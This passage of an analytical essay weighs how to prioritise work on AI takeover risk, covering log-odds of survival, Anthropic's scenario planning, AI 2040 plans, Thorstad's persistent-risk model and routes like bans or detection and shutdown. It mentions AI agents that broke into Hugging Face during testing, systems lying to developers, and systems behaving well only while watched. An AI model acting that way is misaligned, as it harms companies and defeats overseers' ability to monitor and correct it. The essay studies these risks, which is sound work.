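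Yudkowsky replied that people should ultimately care about the probability of survival, and should try to improve the log-odds only while that probability is tiny and they expect more opportunities to improve it. He compared this to a gambler who expects further bets and so stakes only a fraction of their money at a time. That gambler shouldn't stake everything on a 51 percent chance of doubling it, because a loss would leave them nothing to bet with. On this reading, log-odds are a sensible way to measure progress during a long effort, but only if later efforts follow.

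Yudkowsky's account of his own work fits the ordinary measure. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when the chance of survival seemed closer to 50 percent, where the curve is steeper. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard, treating his effort as less valuable when the odds were worse, as the movability formula implies he should. MIRI kept working, though, and wrote in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications were likely a higher priority than research.

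In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival. He objects to the mindset of dying with dignity, which he finds demotivating and depressing, and suggests playing to your outs instead. In card games, a player's outs are the cards that could still win a losing hand, and playing to them means making the moves that pay off if one turns up. His objection is psychological, and whether it applies probably varies from person to person.

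*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* disputes that the odds are very poor. It argues that people have a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even in a "minimal-dignity" future, where efforts to prevent one barely grow. Someone starting a company needs a plan because a company won't appear if nobody does anything, but a takeover might be avoided without everyone first meeting a series of difficult goals. If the default chance of avoiding one is 10 percent instead of 0.5 percent, a unit of effort is worth about 18 times as much.

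### Planning for the scenarios where effort matters

If effort matters most at middling odds, it makes sense to focus on scenarios with those odds. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 90 percent should concentrate on cases harder than they expect, and someone who puts it at 10 percent should concentrate on easier ones.

AI companies have used versions of this idea for years. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the possible difficulty of the problem into three scenarios:

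- In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
- In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people are, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic thought safety research was most likely to have an outsized impact in the intermediate scenarios, and it planned its work around improving them. It also said that in a pessimistic scenario its role would be to collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and to sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous systems.

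The log-odds model supports the emphasis on intermediate scenarios. If three scenarios are equally likely and have survival chances of 99, 50 and 1 percent, about 93 percent of the expected gain from a unit of effort comes from the 50 percent scenario. This calculation assumes the same α in every scenario, so it applies better to ordinary safety research than to an attempt to halt development.

Anthropic acknowledged that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that developers should act as if they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't. This is a demanding rule for a company whose approach to safety research depends on building frontier models. The company has an interest in concluding that the problem is of intermediate difficulty, so outsiders have reason to judge the evidence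 themselves.

*Different senses of alignment by default* uses five levels of difficulty and also considers how people are likely to behave:

1. Intelligence itself leads AI systems to behave well.
2. Market pressure is enough to keep dangerous systems off the market.
3. Market pressure is enough when combined with ordinary concern among employees, existing social norms and the usual responses from governments.
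4. Alignment needs special effort, and a feasible amount would probably succeed.
5. Alignment is so hard that a catastrophe is likely unless people radically restrict AI development.

The essay calls the fourth level the most "affectable", meaning that human choices can make the most difference there. On the first three levels, extra effort is mostly unnecessary. On the fifth, people would have to stop or restrict development, which the essay considers relatively intractable because so many countries and companies would have to cooperate. It gives the fourth level a probability of a little under 50 percent, but argues that this level may still matter most to the decision. Its formula multiplies a world's probability by an intervention's value and tractability in that world.

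That formula is incomplete, because an intervention has effects in every world that might turn out to be the real one. The essay recognises the problem when it warns that policies designed for intractable alignment could be counterproductive if alignment is tractable. To compare two interventions, someone has to add up the effects of each across all the scenarios, including any harm. The following invented figures show the change in the chance of survival, in percentage points:

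| Scenario | Probability | Technical research | Campaign for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment by default (levels 1–3) | 40% | +0.1 | 0 |
| Tractable (level 4) | 45% | +2 | −1 |
| Intractable (level 5) | 15% | 0 | +5 |
| Weighted average | | +0.94 | +0.30 |

Research has the higher average here, almost entirely because of the tractable scenario. If the campaign would add 10 points in the intractable scenario, its average would be 1.05, which is higher than research's, even though that scenario has only a 15 percent probability. Whether a scenario is "affectable" depends on what someone is able to do in it.

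The table also shows the value of finding out which scenario is real. Someone who knew could do research in the first two scenarios and campaign in the third, for an average gain of 1.69 points. That is 0.75 points more than research alone, so perfect information would be worth almost as much as the whole research programme. Nobody can get perfect information, but Anthropic called finding out the real scenario one of its top priorities, which is reasonable in a field this uncertain.

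### Dividing effort by political will

Recent plans also distinguish possible futures by how much governments and companies are willing to sacrifice for safety. The most ambitious is Plan A, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, presents it as a proposal rather than a prediction.

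Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual members of the team give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures put the chance that the agreement is made and stays sound for a decade at about 2 to 8 percent. Friedman objects that nobody can stress-test a policy by assuming the political transformation it depends on.

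He is right that the plan doesn't show how to produce the political will. It could still be useful if the will appears for some other reason, such as a frightening accident, because governments would then need a detailed proposal quickly. A few researchers can write one with few resources, even if they don't believe anyone will adopt it. A safety team that skipped its own precautions because it expected governments to adopt Plan A would make a serious mistake.

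Other plans assume much less. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes Plan C, the roadmap's plan for a responsible company that leads its competitors by one to twelve months and will use some of that lead for safety. The roadmap's writers say that even then a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. They still work out when the company should pause and how it should use the time, because they think those choices affect the risk. In Plan D, the leading company may keep training more capable systems with its safety team unable to stop it.

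How to divide people among these plans depends on how likely each scenario is, how much preparation would help in it, and how many people are already preparing for it. If everyone works on the scenario with middling odds, the next person may do more good in a harder or easier one. Some work is useful in several scenarios. For example, a better test for deception would help a company under Plan C and inspectors under Plan A.

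*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends choosing plans that can succeed in several ways. It lists eight conditions that must all hold for one AI company's plan to work. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, the plan would have only a 43 percent chance of working. Three alternative routes to the same goal, each with an independent 50 percent chance, would give an 88 percent chance that at least one works. The post also advises planners to cover the main possible futures first, because those account for the most probability, and to add detail later.

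### Hopeful assumptions

Yudkowsky warned in the 2022 post against a tempting misuse of this kind of planning. Someone has a plan that will work only if an unlikely assumption is true. They reason that everyone will die anyway if it's false, so they may as well assume it's true. Then they meet another unwelcome fact and assume that away too.

A person who relies on four independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.16 percent. A scheme that would add 10 percentage points to the chance of survival in that world adds 0.016 points overall. A dull project that adds 0.1 points without needing any of the assumptions helps about six times as much. Yudkowsky's rule was that a person could stake everything on an improbable assumption only once, if there were ever a good argument for doing so. He also thought that people who make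 such assumptions rarely keep track of how many they have made.

His alternative was to keep working in the world as it appears to be, to be ready for unexpected good luck. That is closer to playing to one's outs than it sounds. A card player who needs one particular card can plan for it while remembering that it probably won't come. The approach becomes a problem when the player needs four particular cards and bets as though they had already been dealt.

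Planning for a favourable scenario is sound when the planner accounts for how likely the scenario is, multiplies together the probabilities of all the assumptions the plan depends on, and considers what the plan would do if those assumptions were false. Anthropic's emphasis on intermediate scenarios can meet these conditions. The emphasis becomes misleading if the company starts to treat intermediate difficulty as established and stops looking for signs that the problem is harder.

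The easiest effects to forget are those that occur if the assumption is false. An ice-hockey team that is a goal down in the last minute often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. It can plan only for the case where it equalises, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. People who say "we're doomed anyway" treat AI the same way, as if a failed plan couldn't make the outcome worse, but Yudkowsky observed that their desperate schemes are usually harmful.

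The pessimist in the earlier example thinks survival has a 0.1 percent chance but allows a 5 percent probability that the true figure is 50 percent. A reckless scheme might raise the log-odds of survival by 0.1 if the pessimist is right about the danger and lower them by 0.1 if the pessimist is wrong. Weighted by the probability of each case, the scheme would add about 0.01 percentage points to the chance of survival in the first case and subtract about 0.13 in the second. Even by the pessimist's own estimates, its expected harm would be about 13 times its expected benefit.

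## Arguments for putting other risks first

Someone can agree that more work might lower the chance of an extreme AI catastrophe and still think that other risks should come first. Four arguments for this view are common: smaller risks have known remedies, work done without knowing what helps may backfire, a tiny chance of preventing a vast loss shouldn't outweigh everything else, and reducing a danger is worth less if the danger never goes away.

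### Smaller risks with known remedies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for concentrating on ordinary harms in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, with people staying in control of it. If they are right, job losses, discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than a machine takeover. As an argument about priorities, their view runs roughly as follows:

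1. Catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, and nobody knows a reliable way to prevent it.
2. AI's other harms are already here or close, and people know useful ways to limit them.
3. Money, research time and political attention are limited.
4. So the other harms should come first.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, adding that researchers' resources are shrinking.

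Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when the true risk might be zero and further research could find out. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. They think nuclear war is different because nobody can learn whether it will happen by making more observations. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, like the asteroid.

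The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that forecasters can't measure the risk of nuclear war objectively either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. The paper also points out that in early March 2020, some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic because predicting one required several unproven assumptions. One well-chosen example can't show that most speculative dangers are real, but being very unsure whether something is dangerous is still no reason to act as if it were safe. Astronomers, for example, kept measuring the asteroid because they didn't yet know whether it was dangerous.

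Premise 2 relies on what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. For example, to protect a company against AI-written scam emails, they would improve email filters, browsers and staff training instead of trying to build a model that refuses to write scams. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud.

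*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) points out that software for finding security flaws has far outperformed unaided experts for years, and that anyone could download it. Defenders used it to repair their own systems. The paper recommends similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It also acknowledges that American governments have done little of this. Resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the federal government does badly.

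That admission weakens premise 2. A known remedy doesn't help if nobody applies it, just as lemon juice did little to prevent scurvy in the navy before the Admiralty ordered its use. A donor who pays for another report on hospital security may therefore achieve as little as one who pays for another paper on alignment.

### Whether extreme scenarios distract from present harms

Critics often add that talk of extinction does damage by drawing attention away from harms people are already suffering. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

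Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, and in the later studies they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

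People who read the doomsday headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first study, the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose slightly. In the second, ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points out of ten, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. There was no such drop in the larger third study, where people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

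This is good evidence about the opinions of people who have just read a few headlines. But nobody in the experiments had to divide a budget, and a legislator with time for only one bill a year might behave differently.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument as the claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from present problems.

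They find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They accept that some trade-offs are real. One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, and the examples predate the public warnings of 2026.

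It is therefore doubtful that worrying about one kind of risk makes people worry less about the other. Public concern can grow to cover both, but the two still compete for researchers' time, since a researcher can spend a given year on only one.

### How far ordinary defences also protect against a takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor say that work on smaller risks also lowers the extreme one, which would make the choice between them matter less. A misaligned system trying to take over would probably have to break into computers or obtain money or dangerous materials, and defences against human criminals would make this harder.

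The AI Futures Project agrees for systems near human ability, where it thinks such defences buy valuable time, but it doubts they would hold against a superintelligence. A strong password is enough to stop an ordinary thief but not a national intelligence service that is targeting you. So besides securing their computers, intelligence services check that their own staff aren't working for the other side, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

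Much therefore depends on which systems the danger comes from. Suppose the chance of an extreme catastrophe is 10 percent, and three of those points come from systems that ordinary defences could stop. Suppose also that the same money could either halve those three points through better defences or remove a tenth of the other seven through alignment research. Better defences would then lower the risk by 1.5 points, and alignment research by 0.7. If only half a point came from stoppable systems, defences would lower it by 0.25 points and research by 0.95. Nobody knows the real figures, but depending on what they are, even someone who cares only about preventing extinction could rationally spend the next dollar on defences such as hospital software.

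The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. *AI as Normal Technology* argued that a badly behaved system would fail in unimportant tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The agents that broke in were still being tested, yet they attacked a real company. But people remained in control afterwards, roughly as one would expect if ordinary defences work against systems of that ability.

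Some measures help whichever side is right. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project, published in Asterisk. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat all AI systems as possibly misaligned and give none of them the power to cause a catastrophe, and that governments should require transparency and protect whistleblowers. They disagreed about whether other controls could make up for failed alignment in systems that match the best humans at almost everything.

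Other measures reduce one kind of risk but increase the other. Releasing powerful models openly gives defenders better tools and stops a few companies from becoming too dominant. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour it, but acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to contain. So whether work on smaller risks also reduces the large one depends on the measure.

A more general version of the argument is that AI can destroy humanity only if people are careless, greedy or badly informed. On this view, society has plenty of other reasons to guard against those failings, so hardly anyone needs to study takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter. Even careful staff could run the wrong test if they have never considered that a system might behave well only while someone is watching.

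### Work that may make things worse

One argument is that work on AI risk could do harm. If nobody knows what would prevent a catastrophe, it is hard to tell which projects help prevent one and which make AI products more profitable, start a race between countries or reassure the public too soon. A project that is equally likely to help or to harm, by the same amount, has an expected value of zero however large the danger is. On this argument, effort should go to problems where people can at least tell whether their work is likely to help, such as malaria. Handing out nets may do less good than expected, but it is unlikely to cause more malaria.

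Some people inside the field share the worry that AI governance work could do harm. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants for AI governance at Open Philanthropy, has said that almost all the governance projects he looks into seem as likely to do harm as good. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is uncertain whether AI policies help or harm, and by how much, and that restricting who can have powerful AI might make a catastrophe more likely.

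In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, described one way that good technical work could do harm. Company leaders understand some safety problems and will probably hold back a system until those are solved. Other problems are too obscure for them to notice. Suppose a model has one problem of each kind, and researchers solve the obvious one two years sooner than expected. The company then releases the model two years sooner, which leaves two fewer years to solve the obscure problem before release. Dai concludes that work on the obvious problems may have low or even negative value, while work on the obscure ones, or on making them obvious, is worth much more.

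His argument depends on companies waiting to release a system until the obvious problems are solved. If they would release it regardless, solving an obvious problem removes one danger without making the release any earlier.

Doubt about whether a project will help or harm lowers its expected value, but reduces it to zero only if the expected benefit and harm are exactly equal. A project with a 55 percent chance of helping and a 45 percent chance of doing equal harm has a tenth of the value it would have if it were certain to help. One that is equally likely to help or harm is still worth doing if the possible benefit is three times the possible damage. Funders can also screen proposals. If half of a hundred proposals would help and the other half would do equal harm, funding all of them would gain nothing. A review process that judges each one correctly 70 percent of the time would approve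 35 good proposals and 15 bad ones, for a net gain equal to 20 good projects.

If reviewers did no better than a coin toss, however, the benefits and harms of the approved projects would cancel out too, and it is reasonable to ask how much better they do in a field with no agreed method. This is a reason to spend more on studying the effects of particular projects, and to prefer projects that seem unlikely to backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise policymakers to favour measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

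### Safety measures that only postpone failure

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further and argue that safety measures could be dangerous because they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

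Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of that first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

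It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle because the argument seems sound but hardly anyone will accept its conclusion, and they find it hard to refute.

Safety measures that only postpone an AI failure could make it deadlier. Suppose a failure in two years would kill 40,000 people, and the toll doubles with each year of delay as AI grows more powerful. Measures that postpone the failure by three years would raise the toll to 320,000. If they also had some chance of preventing the failure permanently, that chance would have to exceed 87.5 percent for the measures to reduce expected deaths.

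Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become that reliable, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Preventing harm also takes more precision than causing it, much as hitting a bullseye is harder than hitting the wall. Even if defences kept pace with the danger on average, a single period when they fell behind would be enough for disaster, and the later it came, the worse the disaster would be.

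Besides its four premises, the argument needs the first failure to largely determine how bad things get, because it compares first failures. The philosophers themselves give a counterexample in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but 2,000 more people live. Likewise, if AI development would continue after a small disaster towards a large one, preventing the small disaster is simply good.

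They answer that nobody can be sure the later attacks will come, and that losing the village might put the town on its guard. The argument is strongest here because even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would be enough. A disaster that killed a million people would save more lives in expectation than it took if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.012 percentage points. Anyone who thinks a terrible accident would frighten governments into acting has to take that seriously, though the accident might also lead them to rush or learn the wrong lesson.

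But people can learn from failures that kill nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, took steps to pause training after the 2026 break-ins. A test that catches a system lying to its developers also provides a warning without casualties, and premise 3 doesn't obviously apply to such a test, since the test may slow the climb. The premise better fits measures that hide the symptoms, such as training that makes a system polite and reliable in public but leaves the cause of its bad behaviour in place.

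The damage from an AI failure may also have a limit. In a footnote, the philosophers concede that if it does, their argument that postponing a failure makes it worse applies only until AI is powerful enough that a failure might be fatal. Once systems can kill everyone, postponing the failure can't make extinction any more complete, and each year of delay gives more than eight billion people another year of life. The philosophers reply that a more powerful AI could do worse than kill us, for example by keeping people alive to suffer.

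Even if all the premises are true, they don't support prioritising malaria nets over work on AI risk. Someone who is sure that AI development will end in catastrophe should try to stop it.

### Tiny chances of preventing a vast loss

Cappelen and colleagues also consider the view that safety work is worthwhile even if it will almost certainly fail, because so much is at stake. They are unconvinced, and many people feel a similar discomfort with the reasoning used for AI. If a year of one researcher's work has about a one in 100,000 chance of being decisive, multiplying that chance by billions of lives makes the work extraordinarily valuable, but the multiplication looks like a trick. The chance is even smaller for those who think survival is very unlikely whatever anyone does.

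Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007, is a well-known version of the trick. In Nick Bostrom's short 2009 dialogue about it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to come back tomorrow with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger asks how likely he thinks the promise is to be true, and then raises his offer. If Pascal thinks the chance is one in a quadrillion, a reward worth more than a quadrillion wallets gives the trade a positive expected value. A stranger could therefore persuade someone who always maximises expected value to give up anything by promising a large enough reward.

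Fanaticism is the view that this reasoning is correct. On this view, for any guaranteed benefit and any chance, however small, some finite prize is large enough that the chance of winning it is better than the guaranteed benefit.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) defends the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than a certain but modest one. One of his arguments uses a series of trades. Giving up the certainty of saving one life for a 99 percent chance of saving ten seems clearly right. So does the next trade, which again multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the prize by ten. After about 2,300 such trades, the chance is below one in ten billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble, but accepts that a series of improvements is an improvement overall, has to identify a point where no prize, however large, makes up for a barely noticeable drop in probability.

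Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities altogether. The eighteenth-century naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, had already suggested treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as impossible, because a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within a day and didn't worry about it. Monton accepts that the cutoff is partly a matter of individual preference and sets his own much lower than Buffon's.

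Buffon's cutoff would rule out the researcher-year. It would also rule out wearing a seat belt on a short drive, where the chance of a fatal crash is far below one in 10,000. Most people wear one anyway, and nobody considers that fanatical.

The usual reply to the charge of fanaticism is that the whole field's chance of preventing a catastrophe isn't tiny even if each person's is. If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of averting a disaster, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, but if each of them ignores so small a chance, nobody tries. Pascal's mugger is different, because his promise of a huge reward is no more likely to be true if a million people hand over their wallets. The danger from AI is also less far-fetched than his promise, since typical machine-learning researchers put its probability at 5 or 10 percent.

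This answers the objection for a government deciding how large the field should be. A single donor still controls only a small part of the effort. But voters, blood donors and people who don't litter are in the same position, and a rule that excuses all of them from acting is hard to defend.

This reply depends on the field as a whole having a reasonable chance of changing the outcome. If someone puts that chance at one in a trillion, the case for AI work is Pascalian, and Wilkinson's and Monton's views lead to opposite conclusions about it.

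A more modest objection to the big numbers is that they are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that estimates of AI risk come from neither past cases nor a precise model, and that they differ by orders of magnitude. Karnofsky argued on GiveWell's blog in 2011 that people shouldn't take such estimates literally. They should start from the typical result for similar projects and move only part of the way toward a rough estimate. Suppose a year of work by a careful altruist typically saves one life, with most cases within a factor of ten either way, and a calculation puts the figure for a year of alignment research at 190. If the calculation is also accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, a standard statistical adjustment gives about 14 lives. If it is accurate only to within a factor of a hundred, the adjustment gives about three.

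This adjustment removes most of AI work's advantage over other good causes, even without a rule that discounts small probabilities. But its size depends heavily on what counts as normal, and careers aimed at preventing human extinction have no track record from which to calculate an average.

### If the risk never goes away

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning but argues that it gives less support for putting extinction first than people think. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that if the future stays dangerous, preventing extinction wouldn't necessarily protect an enormous future, which is the reason many people give for putting it first.

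His simplest model has two numbers. Humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 20 percent per century, that comes to 4v. Humanity can expect only four more centuries, however long the universe lasts.

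Now let someone cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, a gain of fr. If humanity does survive, it has this century, worth v, and a future that looks just like the one before, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. Together these come to v ÷ r. The value of the intervention is therefore:

fr × (v ÷ r) = fv

The size of the risk cancels out of the calculation, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is large or small, and eliminating it (f = 1) is worth exactly one century. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off a 1 percent risk is worth a whole century, but taking one point off a 20 percent risk is worth a twentieth of one, because the next century carries another 20 percent risk.

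This is a problem for anyone who prioritizes preventing extinction because the risk is so high. It also affects pessimists who expect that nobody will ever find a way to control AI, since they have the most reason to think the risk will continue.

The standard reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, which Thorstad and others call the time of perils. If the risk falls sharply afterwards, humanity can expect a long future once it survives this century. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is otherwise 20 percent per century until the dangerous period ends.

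| Length of dangerous period, including this century | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v |
| 10 centuries | 0.36v | 2.8v |
| 20 centuries | 0.13v | 0.39v |
| Forever | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the dangerous period is short and the future after it is very safe, the work is worth 200 times as much as it would be under constant risk. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, most of that advantage disappears. Thorstad argues that the reply works only if the risk falls both soon and very far, and he thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are weak. Settling other planets, for example, would protect people from an asteroid, but perhaps not from a hostile AI system that could follow them.

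For AI in particular, there are some reasons to expect the risk to fall. If researchers learn how to align a superintelligence, later generations will still know how. In Thorstad's model, halving the risk in this century alone is worth half a century, but halving it in every century, from 20 percent to 10, is worth five centuries. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might also help them deal with pandemics and war. But knowing how to build a safe system doesn't stop someone else from building an unsafe one, and if every future developer has to get it right, the danger could last as long as people keep building AI.

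Thorstad's argument doesn't affect the value of saving people who are already alive. Removing a 20 percent risk of extinction would save about 1.7 billion of them in expectation, even if their descendants had only a few centuries left. Only someone who prioritizes AI for the sake of trillions of future people has to defend the claim that the danger will end. But someone who prioritizes it for the sake of people living now still has to show that work on AI saves more of them than work on malaria does.

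## Preventing the catastrophe by not building the system

People could prevent an AI catastrophe by not building a superintelligence. Those who say that nobody knows how to prevent the catastrophe usually mean that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Dozens of countries have prevented a great deal of disease by banning asbestos, even though nobody has found a way to make its fibres harmless in the lungs.

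Persuasion's June 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence because "there is no technical solution in sight". People who want to work on other problems start from the same premise.

A tractability score therefore depends on which actions the scorer considers. Suppose doubling the research on alignment would solve 0.1 percent of the problem, while doubling the smaller effort to secure an international ban would solve 1 percent. A donor who considered only research would underrate the problem's tractability tenfold. But a ban works only if governments agree to it and enforce it, and many people who want a ban doubt that governments will.

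### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive AI for the next few thousand years:

- Progress stalls because extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard to build.
- Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- People build extremely powerful systems, but the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
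- People build systems that would destroy humanity, but reliably detect and disable them.

Only the last two require anyone to make a superintelligence safe. "Survive" has a fairly loose meaning here, so a world in which AI systems ran every government but left people free in their private lives would count, even though humans would have lost control of the future.

Cappelen and colleagues find serious difficulties with all four. Progress might stall if developers run out of human-written text to train on, or if larger language models never learn to plan. But obstacles like these are more likely to last decades than thousands of years. The danger also doesn't require superintelligence, since millions of systems with only human-level ability could end up running much of the economy and many weapons.

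The third route does not require full alignment. A system that pursued only mathematics, or left Earth to explore space, would be harmless enough. But companies train AI systems to help them beat their competitors, and almost any goal requires resources that people also want. If a system did leave peacefully, its makers would build another that they could use. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that people could deter systems far more powerful than themselves.

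Detection and shutdown must work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small risks add up. Perfect safety could also undermine itself, because developers who had it would be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power.

A ban avoids these technical problems but needs political agreement. Leaders would have to accept that the danger is real, give up the profits and trust their rivals to do the same. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents might persuade them, particularly if the accidents were large, clearly caused by AI and couldn't be blamed on an easily fixed fault. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. However, air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, and governments still haven't banned most of its causes. No ban that followed an accident has lasted close to a thousand years.

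The estimated chance of destruction is the product of the chances that each route fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows the chance of success that different people might give each route.

| View | Progress stalls | Ban | Harmless goals | Detection and shutdown | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
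| Most hope in harmless goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

These inputs are illustrations, so the table doesn't measure the risk, but it does show how quickly modest disagreements compound. Giving each route a 25 percent chance of working leaves a 32 percent chance of destruction, while giving each 5 percent leaves an 81 percent chance. (The paper has 24 percent instead of 32, apparently by mistake.) Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and think it is hard to get the risk below about 5 percent without them. Even someone who is 80 percent sure that a stall or a ban will save us needs the other two routes to have a combined 75 percent chance of working, if neither does, to bring the risk down to 5 percent.

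The same arithmetic shows why losing hope in alignment can make work on a ban more valuable. By the estimates of the person who puts most hope in a ban, a campaign that raised the ban's chance from 30 to 40 percent would lower the chance of destruction by 6.8 percentage points. If this person then decided that the last two routes had no chance at all, the risk without the campaign would rise to 66.5 percent, but the same campaign would lower it by 9.5 points.

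Work on one way of preventing a catastrophe can hinder another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that saves a small city in 2030, so nobody feels the need to stop AI development, and a more powerful AI system destroys humanity in 2040. They suggest that people who count on a ban should work on making accidents lead to regulation, and may have reason to prefer laws that hold companies liable after harm occurs to laws that require licences in advance. That preference is doubtful, because a government that already licenses AI systems has some of the inspectors and legal powers it would need to enforce a ban.

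### How MIRI came to favour a halt

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. In 2017 it began an engineering-heavy research programme. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme had "largely failed".

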